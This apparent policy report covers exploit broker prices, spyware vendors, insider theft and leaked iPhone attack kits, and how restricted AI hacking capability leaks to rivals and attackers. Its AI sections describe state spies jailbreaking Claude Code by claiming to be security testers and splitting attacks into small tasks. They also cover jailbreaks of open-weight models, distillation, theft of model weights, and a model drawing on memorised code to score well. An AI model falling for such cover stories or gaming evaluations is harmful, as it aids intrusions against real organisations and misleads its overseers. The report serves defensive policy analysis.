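Brokers kept their prices private until November 2015, when Zerodium, a company in Washington, published a list. Its chief executive joked that the first rule of the business was to "never discuss prices publicly", as Security Affairs' *Zerodium price list for secret Hacking methods* reported. Other brokers later published lists of their own. The highest advertised prices for taking over a phone have risen enormously:

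| Date | Broker | iPhone | Android |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | Zerodium | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| September 2019 | Zerodium | $2 million | $2.5 million |
| September 2023 | Operation Zero, Russia | $20 million | $20 million |
| 2024 | Crowdfense, United Arab Emirates | $7 million | $5 million |

Paganini (2019) reported the 2019 prices, and TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* lists Crowdfense's. These prices are the most a broker says it will pay, and a high figure is good advertising. Actual deals can be much smaller. Two months after Operation Zero advertised $20 million, it agreed to pay $2 million for a tool stolen from an American contractor, according to Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*. Prosecutors have not said what that tool attacked, so it may not have been a phone exploit.

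Prices have risen partly because phones have become harder to attack. A successful phone exploit now generally needs a chain of several flaws, each of which might once have sold for a high price on its own, according to CPO Magazine. But prices fall when supply grows. In 2019 Zerodium cut its top payment for one kind of iPhone exploit from $1.5 million to $1 million because researchers had "flooded" the market, 9to5Mac (2019) reported. Zerodium later stopped buying some iPhone exploits for a few months because it had too many, according to SecurityWeek.

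Secrecy also raises the price. TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro, runs a programme that buys flaws and reports them to the software's makers. Its hacking contests have paid up to $250,000 for a full attack on a phone, while Crowdfense offers 20 to 40 times what the contests pay. TrendAI says brokers pay this premium because the flaw stays secret and usable as a weapon. Part of the gap may also reflect reliability, since a contest entry has to work on one phone on one day, while a spy agency wants an exploit that works consistently on many. For home routers, brokers pay only about two to five times as much as the contests.

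AI could increase supply far more than the researchers of 2019 did. Crowdfense lists a price of $100,000 for an exploit that gives an ordinary user complete control of a Linux machine. At that price, the exploits that GPT-6 Cyber wrote for 588 previously unknown Linux flaws would cost almost $59 million, about twice the $30 million budget Crowdfense announced for all its purchases. No broker would buy them all, and the price would collapse if someone tried to sell them all, but a dishonest customer would need to sell only a few to profit.

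AI models sold to the public can also help with this work. In October, the security company XBOW used an OpenAI model to build an attack on Chrome that combined three flaws, which Google has since fixed. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026) reported that the attack took six days to build and valued the exploit at $250,000.

Someone who stole an exploit would have no trouble finding buyers. *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day* (Antipov, 2026) describes a study by the Russian security firm BI.ZONE of exploits offered on criminal forums between January and October 2026. About a third were for Microsoft products, and 27% of all the exploits offered were for turning limited access into greater control. Some deals closed in under six hours, which leaves little time to check the buyer. The researchers didn't confirm that the exploits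 worked.

### Hacking Team

Hacking Team sold spyware that could copy messages, calls and files from a target's phone or computer. The company said it sold only to governments, refused countries on international blacklists, and would stop supporting customers that abused the product. Outsiders could not check these claims until July 2015, when an intruder published about 400 gigabytes of the company's files.

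The files included a €480,000 invoice from 2012 to the intelligence service of Sudan, a country under a UN arms embargo over the war in Darfur. UN investigators had asked Hacking Team about Sudan, and the company had said it was not currently selling there. An internal list of customers marked Sudan and Russia as "not officially supported". Hacking Team knew who its customer was, so better identity checks would not have prevented the sale.

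Hacking Team's dealings with Ethiopia show how hard it can be for a seller to give up a paying customer. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported in 2014 and again in 2015 that someone had used the company's spyware against Ethiopian journalists in the United States. According to the leaked e-mails, Hacking Team suspended the service after the second report but later discussed a new contract with more supervision and a higher price.

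After the leak, Hacking Team warned that terrorists and extortionists could now use its technology. Within days, criminals had added one of its Flash exploits to kits that infect the computers of people who visit a web page. Adobe quickly patched the flaw. Italy withdrew Hacking Team's general export licence in 2016, and a new owner renamed the company Memento Labs in 2019.

### NSO Group

The Israeli company NSO Group said it sold Pegasus, its spyware for phones, only to government agencies, to fight terrorism and serious crime. Israel's defence ministry had to license each export. In a 2021 report, NSO said it had turned down more than $300 million of business over human rights concerns and had cut off five customers since 2016.

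If those figures are right, NSO's vetting prevented some sales at a real cost to the company. But NSO also approved governments that spied on their critics. Citizen Lab and Amnesty International found traces of Pegasus on the phones of journalists, lawyers and opposition politicians in many countries. Targets in Mexico included campaigners for a tax on sugary drinks. In 2021 Reuters reported that attackers had used NSO's spyware on the iPhones of at least nine US State Department employees.

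NSO said that customers of its Pegasus spyware chose the targets and that it couldn't see whom they picked. When it received a complaint, it could ask the customer for records and end the customer's access if it found misuse. So NSO usually investigated only after someone had discovered the spyware, which was built to be hard to detect.

A lawsuit by WhatsApp undermined NSO's claim to be a mere supplier. WhatsApp sued in 2019 after attackers used its service to target about 1,400 phones. According to the court filings, a customer only had to enter a phone number, and NSO's system carried out the attack. NSO also kept developing ways to attack through WhatsApp after the lawsuit began. In December 2024 a federal judge in California held NSO liable for the hacking, and in May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $168 million. In October 2025 the judge cut the award to about $4 million but permanently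 barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp.

Pegasus is closer to a hosted AI model than to an ordinary exploit, because it depended on systems that NSO ran and could switch off. By 2024 NSO had disconnected ten customers for abuse, according to the filings. Disconnection was a real control, but NSO used it late because it had arranged not to see what its customers were doing. AI companies could have a similar problem if their customers hold the only records of how they use a model. Under Anthropic's plan for customer-held records, its ability to detect abuse early would depend largely on whether it can still examine those records without waiting for a victim to complain.

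### The manager who sold Trenchant's tools

Hacking Team and NSO chose customers they should have refused. Trenchant, part of the American defence contractor L3Harris, builds exploits for the United States and its allies, but one of its managers secretly sold eight of its tools to Operation Zero.

The manager, Peter Williams, had worked for an Australian intelligence agency. Williams first wrote to the Russian broker in April 2022 under a false name and agreed a price of $240,000 for the first tool, with further payments once the broker confirmed that it worked. The contract also offered payment for updates, for example if the software's maker fixed the flaw and Williams found a way around the fix. For the eighth tool, Operation Zero agreed to pay $300,000 at first and then two instalments of $100,000. The contracts promised more than $4 million in total, and Williams collected about $1.3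 million of it.

Trenchant kept its tools on a network with no connection to the internet. That protected them from outside hackers, but Williams had access to everything on the network and could copy files onto a portable device. In October 2024 the FBI told Trenchant that some of its code had reached a foreign broker. The company opened an internal inquiry and put Williams, its new general manager, in charge. Trenchant then fired one of Williams's subordinates. Williams discovered that a broker in South Korea was selling some of the same code, which meant that the tools had spread beyond the first buyer. Williams still signed another contract with Operation Zero in June 2025.

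Williams confessed that August, after FBI agents showed him the contracts and payment records. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* says the stolen tools were meant only for the US government and selected allies, and puts the contractor's loss at $35 million. Williams's lawyer argued that the tools were commercial products that Trenchant could have sold to any customer without the government's permission.

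On the day of the sentencing, the Treasury and the State Department sanctioned Operation Zero and its owner. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, part of the action rested on a law against trade-secret theft that the government had never used before. By then the broker had resold the tools to "at least one unauthorized user", according to Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm* (2026). The sanctions can't recover those copies, though they may deter future deals.

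### Coruna

In March 2026 Google described an iPhone attack kit that had passed through at least three groups in one year. Its developers had apparently named the kit Coruna. It contained 23 exploits, which combined into five complete ways of taking over a phone. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces what happened:

1. In February 2025, Google captured part of the kit when a customer of an unnamed surveillance company used it against selected targets.
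2. In the summer, a suspected Russian espionage group hid it on many hacked Ukrainian websites, where it attacked selected iPhone users in one area.
3. Late in the year, criminals operating from China put it on a large number of fake financial websites and attacked vulnerable iPhones anywhere, looking for cryptocurrency and bank details.

Each new holder of the kit used it less selectively than the last. The mobile security firm iVerify called the kit's spread the first known mass attack of its kind on iPhones, according to Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026).

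Coruna may also have come from Trenchant. Two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had built at least part of it (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026, *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence*). An iVerify founder said the code resembled tools that others had publicly attributed to the US government (quoted in Schneier on Security, 2026, *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked*). The Russian security company Kaspersky (2026) found that Coruna was an updated version of the software behind an earlier espionage campaign against iPhones.

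Nobody has shown that Williams sold Coruna to the Russians, and how the kit leaked is still unclear, according to Pixel Envy's *TechCrunch*. Google thinks its spread suggests an active market for second-hand exploits. A second Google Threat Intelligence Group report that same month found that another iPhone attack, DarkSword, had also reached several groups.

Coruna did its widest damage after Apple had fixed flaws that it relied on. Apple patched one of the main flaws in January 2024, but the criminals were still using it against iPhones with old software almost two years later. An exploit that is no longer secret may be worth little to a spy agency but still be useful to a thief. An exploit leaked from a customer of an AI seller could therefore remain dangerous long after a patch comes out.

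### Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike is the closest of these products to what OpenAI and Anthropic sell to security testers. Hired testers use it to imitate an intruder. After breaking into a machine, they install a small program that takes instructions from their server, which lets them search for files, steal passwords and move to other machines. Fortra, the American company that owns Cobalt Strike, checks buyers before selling them a licence.

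Criminals got Cobalt Strike without passing Fortra's checks on buyers, mostly by removing the licence check from copies and sharing them. The security firm Proofpoint reported that attackers' use of Cobalt Strike rose 161% between 2019 and 2020. By 2023, Microsoft had linked pirated copies to more than 68 ransomware attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries.

Google's researchers found in 2022 that pirated copies of Fortra's tool were usually at least one version behind the official one. But an old version can still control a hospital's computers, so withholding updates is less effective against a tool like this than against an exploit that stops working after a patch.

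In 2023 Fortra, Microsoft and a health industry threat-sharing group obtained a US court order allowing them to cut off servers that criminals used to run pirated copies of Fortra's software. In one week in June 2024, an international police operation led by Britain's National Crime Agency reported 690 internet addresses to the companies hosting them, and 593 were offline by the end of the week. In March 2025 Fortra said the number of unauthorised copies it observed had fallen by 80% over two years.

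That large fall shows that piracy does not have to be permanent. But the figure comes from the seller and counts copies of one product, not attacks. Some criminals switched to competing tools such as Brute Ratel or Sliver. The campaign also came more than a decade after Cobalt Strike first went on sale, and it needed courts, police and one of the world's largest software companies.

Criminals can also get past vetting. In 2022 the head of the security firm AdvIntel said that former members of the ransomware gang Conti had set up fake American companies to obtain licences for Brute Ratel, another commercial tool for testers. Anthropic's extra requirements for small firms would make this trick slower and more expensive, but a gang could still buy an existing company.

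### What outside pressure achieved

Governments began to put serious pressure on spyware companies in November 2021, when the US Commerce Department added NSO to its Entity List. American suppliers then needed a licence to sell technology to NSO, which the department would normally refuse. The listing hurt NSO, which was already in debt, and made the company harder to sell. L3Harris, which owns Trenchant, negotiated to buy NSO's technology in 2022, but the talks collapsed after the White House objected.

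In March 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14093, which bars US agencies from using commercial spyware that poses a significant security risk to the United States or that foreign governments have misused in specified ways. A spyware company that sells to abusive governments therefore risks losing the US government, one of the richest buyers in the world, as a customer. The order doesn't ban spyware, and it leaves agencies to judge whether a particular product is acceptable.

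In 2024 the State Department adopted a policy of refusing visas to people involved in the misuse of spyware, including those who profit from it. It applied the policy to 13 people that April. The Treasury also imposed sanctions on people and companies behind Intellexa, which makes the spyware Predator. Researchers at Recorded Future saw Predator activity fall afterwards, then recover as its operators set up new servers.

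American pressure on spyware companies weakened in 2025. In August the government lifted a hold on a $2 million contract between its immigration enforcement agency and Paragon, a spyware company founded in Israel. That autumn an American investment group took control of NSO. In December the Treasury removed three people linked to Intellexa from its sanctions list. The government still uses sanctions in this trade, as it did against Operation Zero in February 2026, though that broker had bought stolen American tools.

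Courts have produced clearer results in some ways. The WhatsApp case forced NSO to disclose how its product worked, and the injunction barred a specific kind of attack. But the case took six years and depended on the money and engineers of Meta, which owns WhatsApp. A journalist with an infected phone would have struggled to bring the same case.

Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to set international standards for commercial cyber intrusion capabilities, which include spyware and other hacking tools. Its first result was a 2025 code of practice for governments, which 27 states have signed. On 11 November 2026, 14 governments, including the United States, endorsed guidelines for the companies that develop, sell or finance these tools. Martin (2026), in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*, reports that companies following the guidelines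 would vet customers, build in technical protections, monitor for abuse, and stop sales and support when there is a credible risk of serious misuse.

Those requests resemble the rules that AI companies already apply to their approved customers. But the guidelines are voluntary and carry no penalties, and fewer than half of the 43 countries represented at the conference endorsed them. Campaigners had asked for more, including mandatory kill switches, according to *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026). An analyst at the Stimson Center, an American think tank, told Starks that there is no clear way to track what each country does.

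Delegates also discussed how AI might affect the process, and the French foreign ministry said this work would continue. An AI company could adopt the guidelines now without changing much. The guidelines would be more useful if governments made them a condition of their contracts, as Executive Order 14093 does for spyware. Governments also buy cyber models, so they could refuse to buy from a company that did not monitor its customers.

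### A copy and a service

Once Trenchant's tools reached Operation Zero, Trenchant couldn't stop the broker from using or reselling them. A company that hosts an AI model, by contrast, can record each request, limit how much a customer does in a day, and close an account within minutes. Customers never receive the model itself, so they can't pirate it as criminals pirated Cobalt Strike.

Hosting does not solve every problem in this history:

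| What went wrong | Example | With a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals copied the product | Cobalt Strike | Largely prevented, unless someone steals the model, though they can share or steal accounts |
| A false company passed the checks | Brute Ratel | Still possible, but the seller can close the account |
| An approved customer abused the product | NSO Group | Still possible, but the seller can look for it in the records |
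| The seller knowingly kept a bad customer | Hacking Team | Still possible |
| An employee stole from the seller | Trenchant | Still possible |
| The exploits passed from group to group | Coruna | Still possible for exploits the model has written |

An employee who stole a model would do more damage than Williams did, because the model could keep producing new exploits. The eight tools Williams took would each lose much of their value as software makers patched the flaws behind them. AI companies should therefore learn from Trenchant and make sure that no employee can copy a model alone or oversee an investigation into their own conduct.

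Outputs are harder to control, because closing an account doesn't recover the exploits a customer has saved, and one of the customer's employees could sell them. The Coruna exploit kit shows that several groups that would never have passed a seller's checks can use the same kit.

An AI company that hosts its system, however, may have a record of the flaw and could report it to the software's maker, which could then release a patch. Exploit brokers have little reason to do this because it would destroy their own product, whereas most of an AI company's customers are defenders who want flaws fixed. This remedy works only if the company keeps useful records and is free to act on them.

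The customers also differ. NSO sold to a few dozen government agencies that wanted to spy on people, so its business inherently carried a risk of abuse. A bank that wants to test its own network has much less reason to misuse a model. But AI companies may approve thousands of organisations, far too many to investigate as closely as NSO said it investigated its customers. They will have to catch misuse mainly by monitoring customers after approval, which was the weakest part of NSO's controls.

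## How restricted AI capability leaks and how fast rivals catch up

Attackers can still get an ability that a company wants to restrict, even if the company hosts the model and doesn't hand out copies. They can lie to the company, borrow someone else's access, get around the safeguards on a public model, train their own model on its answers, or steal the model. They can also wait until a competitor builds something as good. The company can make most of these routes harder, but it has almost no influence over what competitors build.

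### Spies posing as testers

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that somebody was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a few of them.

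Claude's training should have made it refuse, so the spies told it that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They also wrote software that split each attack into small jobs and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each job, such as scanning a server or trying a stolen password, looked legitimate on its own.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, it spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw and writing an exploit. A person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack. People also decided when to use stolen passwords and which data to take. They had to check Claude's work because it sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery.

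Persistent activity eventually exposed the campaign. At its peak, Claude was carrying out several operations per second, far more than a person could. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the campaign and banned accounts as it found them. Monitoring caught the campaign only after some of the break-ins had happened, and a more patient group might have gone undetected for longer.

Claude Code was a general product, so the spies only had to convince the model. A Red Team customer also has to convince Anthropic's staff, which would stop many criminals. But an intelligence service can afford to run a real security firm for a year, and its requests would then look much like any other tester's.

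### A contractor's access

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview for about 50 organisations, a few people in a private Discord channel also started using it. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account of how they did it. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had some access. The group then guessed where the model was, using details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

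The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web, and still had access two weeks after the launch. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) says the group had used Mythos regularly, though not for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access extended beyond the contractor's systems.

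If Bloomberg's account is right, the mistake resembles the missing check in the dental booking program and has a similar remedy. The system should check that each user is allowed to use that particular model, even if they already have a valid login for something else.

David Lindner, security chief at the software security company Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also assumed that China already had the model, but offered no evidence. The known facts support the narrower criticism that Anthropic chose its partners carefully but still lost control through a supplier. Anthropic now requires Red Team customers to use strict logins and company-controlled devices, and these controls are just as necessary for its own contractors.

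### Safeguards on public models

Some people jailbreak public models, meaning they get them to do what their safeguards are supposed to prevent. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A company can fix the filters for every user at once on a model it hosts, but not on a model people have already downloaded.

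In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues tested an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. Simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers published this through Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, so an independent check is useful. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two earlier Chinese open-weight models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found that safeguards hardly hindered its testing.

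Better training would not solve this, AISI explains, because someone who has the weights can often reverse the training that makes a model refuse.

### Learning from a model's answers

A competitor can also copy some of a model's ability without breaking in. In a method called distillation, it sends the model a huge number of requests, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones.

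In June, researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation of both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8", according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and the suggestion remains unproven. A high score doesn't prove distillation, because a company that did all its own training could get one too.

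Copying may also have limits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3, another Chinese model, is so far behind at writing exploits. This is plausible because a copier can learn only from the answers it gets, and the public versions of American models block most exploit work. If this explanation is right, filters slow down competitors as well as criminals, and a dishonest customer with unfiltered access would be especially valuable to a copier.

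Sellers can cap the number of requests and look for accounts that work through large sets of unrelated problems. A vetted customer who did this would stand out quickly, having declared one purpose and a short list of staff. On a public service, someone copying the model can spread the requests over many accounts, so the seller can make distillation harder but probably can't prevent it.

### Stealing the weights

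A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, stored as large files. A thief who copied them could run the model indefinitely without filters or monitoring, and could pass it on. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later somebody posted them online. Customers of OpenAI and Anthropic never receive weights, so a thief would have to be an insider or break into the company or one of its suppliers. Anthropic's statement gives no sign that the Discord group obtained any weights.

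The size of a model's weights helps the defender because large files take longer to steal over a network. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. If a company let no more than 10 gigabytes a day leave the machines that hold the weights, a thief would need 280 days to send them all out. Customers would hardly notice the limit, because the answers they receive are mostly text. The limit would not stop an employee who walked out with the weights on a storage device, as the manager at Trenchant did with its exploits.

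### What Kimi K3 could do

Competitors can also train a capable model themselves. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights by the end of the month. Before it did, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the model together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the results.

One of their tests was ExploitBench, which covers 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8. The model is given each flaw and tries to exploit it, earning credit for each stage it reaches. The last stage is full code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target. The other test was The Last Ones, the British institute's 32-step simulated network.

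| Measure | Kimi K3 | Best closed American models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, full code execution | 0 of 41 flaws | 20 of 41 on average |
| The Last Ones, average step reached | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| The Last Ones, full completions | 1 of 10 attempts | 6 or 7 of 10 |

Kimi K3 scored 32% overall on ExploitBench, a clear advance over the 24% scored by GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model. But Kimi K3 could complete only the early and middle stages of an exploit, which are less useful to an attacker than a finished exploit.

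The testers ran the American models with their system-level safeguards off to see the most they could do. That is the right way to compare skill, but a criminal who can't get vetted access has to choose between a stronger model that blocks most attack work and a weaker one that doesn't. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

The network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. TechInformed points out that the single completion shows Kimi K3 could finish the route under those conditions, but not how reliably it could attack real companies. Ten attempts are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely. It could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 44%.

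Even a low success rate can be useful to someone who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent one in ten chance of success, ten attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success. AISI estimates that a full attempt with GLM-5.2 costs about $46. On a real network, however, failed attempts might alert the owner.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports similar results from different tests. Kimi K3 could continue a long attack despite repeated setbacks, while GLM-5.2 had often stalled early and solved nothing in the same set. On a harder set focused on vulnerability research, Kimi K3 made progress but had no verified successes either.

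### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 about a month later, on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had trained it specifically for cyber tasks and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary limit with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have such tools too.

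Z.ai's own description, *GLM-5.3*, says the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, which came out only two months earlier. It says every gain came from post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned from a large body of general data. A competitor can therefore greatly improve its model's hacking ability without repeating the initial training, which is the most expensive part. Post-training is also when a company would train on another model's answers, so Z.ai's description doesn't rule out distillation.

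Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double its predecessor's score, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). Z.ai and its research partners also used the model to find 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects. Outside tests by Japan's AI Safety Institute confirmed the improvement, finding that the model's ability to develop exploits had more than doubled, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

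Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In one successful approach, it took over an application and used it to reach internal services that outsiders could not see. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 still trails the leading models.

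Fasano and colleagues write that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived", because GLM-5.3 can also build complete exploits without human help. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to take 6 to 12 months to reach this point, but Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, took less than three months.

### Estimating the lag

To estimate how far open-weight models are behind, researchers take an open model's score, find the closed model that first did as well, and count the months between the two releases. The answer depends heavily on the test:

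| Test | Open model | Closed model with a similar result | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5 months |
| First completion of The Last Ones | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Just over 3 months |

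CAISI agreed with the first row and judged GLM-5.2 to be about as good as Opus 4.6 at cyber tasks. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed by mid-2026.

The gap may not have narrowed since. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models of six or seven months earlier on an index kept by the research group Epoch AI. Counting back from August puts those models in January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. This finding is compatible with that of Fasano and colleagues, though the two seem to conflict. Fasano and colleagues asked whether GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits at all, while Epoch compares overall scores, and a model can build complete exploits and still score lower on average.

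Any single benchmark is weak evidence of how far behind a company is. The last row of the table suggests that Kimi K3 was about three months behind, yet on ExploitBench it completed none of the exploits that the best closed models had managed about half the time. All 41 ExploitBench tasks also concern one piece of software, so a company that happened to train its model on browser flaws would look closer to the lead than it was. On CyberGym, a test of finding and reasoning about flaws, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5, released in June, scored 83.8%, which would put Z.ai only two months behind.

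Code remembered from training can also distort the scores. Irregular hid flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular reviewed, the model had drawn on code it remembered. A model that remembers the original code can look for what has changed, but this method doesn't help it find an unknown flaw in unfamiliar software. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so the problem doesn't necessarily favour open or closed models, but it makes equal scores harder to interpret.

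The best estimate of how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones in mid-2026 is four to seven months, because it comes from the broadest set of tests. If the same lag applied to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, an open-weight model would match it between January and April 2027. The lag could be longer. The AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that its results don't predict whether open models can repeat the unusually large jumps that closed models made in April, and Astra has since made another. AISI has not yet published results for any open-weight model on Zero Energy, the harder network that Astra solved.

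### What a head start is worth

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders, but defenders benefit only from fixes they finish before the lag ends. Suppose the company behind the dental booking program gets a restricted model on 1 January and finds 60 serious flaws that day. Its programmers fix eight a month, and each fix takes two months to reach all the clinics. An equally good open-weight model comes out on 1 June.

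The lag is five months, but a fix released after 1 April won't reach every clinic in time. The company therefore has three useful months, in which it fixes 24 flaws. As a formula:

flaws closed in time = fixes per month × (lag − wait for access − time to install)

The result can't exceed the number of flaws found, and it is zero if the waiting and installing use up the whole lag. Small changes matter a lot:

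| Change to the example | Flaws closed in time, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| None | 24 |
| The lag is 4 months | 16 |
| The lag is 7 months | 40 |
| The company waits a month for access | 16 |
| Clinics install fixes in one month | 32 |
| Programmers fix twice as many a month | 48 |

A seller taking a month to approve the company does as much damage here as a competitor catching up a month sooner. Hiring more programmers helps more than competitors taking two months longer to catch up.

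On 1 June, 20 of the flaws have no fix. For another 16, the company has released a fix that has not reached every clinic. These 16 may be the most dangerous, because the fix can reveal the flaw. Mozilla, for example, publishes some Firefox fixes in its source code before it sends the update to users. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that Epoch had GLM-5.3 turn such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Once a user opened a web page, the attacker could take files from the computer. Firefox has more than 200 million users, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

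Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start of less than five months, from the announcement of Mythos Preview to the planned release of GLM-5.3's weights. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 flaws, but the head start helped users only if they had installed the fixes by that release date.

Some people doubt that the head start mattered much. In early autumn, Lambert argued that GLM-5.3 matched Mythos, that little had changed more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, and that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits that argument after a wave of critical flaw disclosures in October. Lambert largely stands by it but is now nervous about it, and thinks "fine" may be the wrong word for the expensive repairs ahead. The quiet month after GLM-5.3's release is also limited evidence,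 because defenders had already had time to use Mythos by then, and they would not have had that time if it had leaked in April.

### Which routes a seller can close

| Route | What the seller can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| False purpose | Check customers, and look for attacks spread over many small requests | Break-ins before anyone notices |
| Supplier access | Check each user's permission for each model, and control contractors' devices | Dishonest insiders |
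| Weakened safeguards | Repair the filters on hosted models | Jailbreaks nobody has reported |
| Distillation | Limit requests, and watch for bulk collection of answers | Copying through many accounts |
| Theft of weights | Limit outgoing data, and let nobody copy the weights alone | No way to recall a stolen copy |
| Independent development | Almost nothing | Competitors with their own models |

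ORF Middle East argues that American restrictions have moved the frontier instead of curbing attacks, since Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models. The best closed models are still American, so the frontier has not moved, but ORF is right that customers rejected by American sellers can turn to Chinese models. Moonshot and Z.ai do not need an American seller's approval to publish their weights, and the US government's order of June 2026 bound only Anthropic.

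A competitor's model also weakens the controls on the other routes by which capability leaks. Anthropic told other companies about the 2025 espionage campaign, which could help those companies recognise the spies if they opened accounts there. But the spies could now download GLM-5.3 and run it on their own machines, where no company would see their requests.

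## Whether defenders gain more than attackers

How much defenders gain from a head start depends on how quickly they can fix the flaws they find and install the fixes. AI models have sped up some parts of that work far more than others.

### From discovery to installation

Suppose a model scans the dental booking program and flags the missing check that lets one patient read another's record. The clinics are not yet any safer. Several things still have to happen:

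1. Discovery: the model marks a piece of code as suspicious, perhaps within minutes.
2. Confirmation: somebody shows that an outsider could reach the flaw and do harm with it.
3. Report: the finder privately tells the people who maintain the software, who check whether they already knew.
4. Patch: a programmer writes a fix and tests whether it breaks anything else.
5. Release: the company publishes the corrected version.
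6. Installation: each clinic updates its own copy, perhaps after a test or on a quiet weekend.

Finding flaws used to require scarce experts, which limited how many flaws reached the later steps of confirming and patching. Models have removed much of that limit, and they can help with the later steps too. Anthropic says many Glasswing partners now write patches with Mythos. But a person still has to decide whether a fix is acceptable, and for much important software very few people can. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that in 94% of the widely used open-source projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote more than 90% of the code added in a year.

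Installing the fix can be the slowest step, and neither whoever found the flaw nor the programmer controls it. If the booking company runs the program on its own servers, it protects every clinic the same day by updating one copy, but if each clinic runs its own copy, the company can only remind them to update.

Releasing the patch also starts a race between users installing it and attackers exploiting the flaw, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions and search only the part that changed. Keeping the announcement vague doesn't prevent this, because the patch itself reveals the flaw. Keeping the source code secret only slows attackers down, since they can compare the compiled programs instead.

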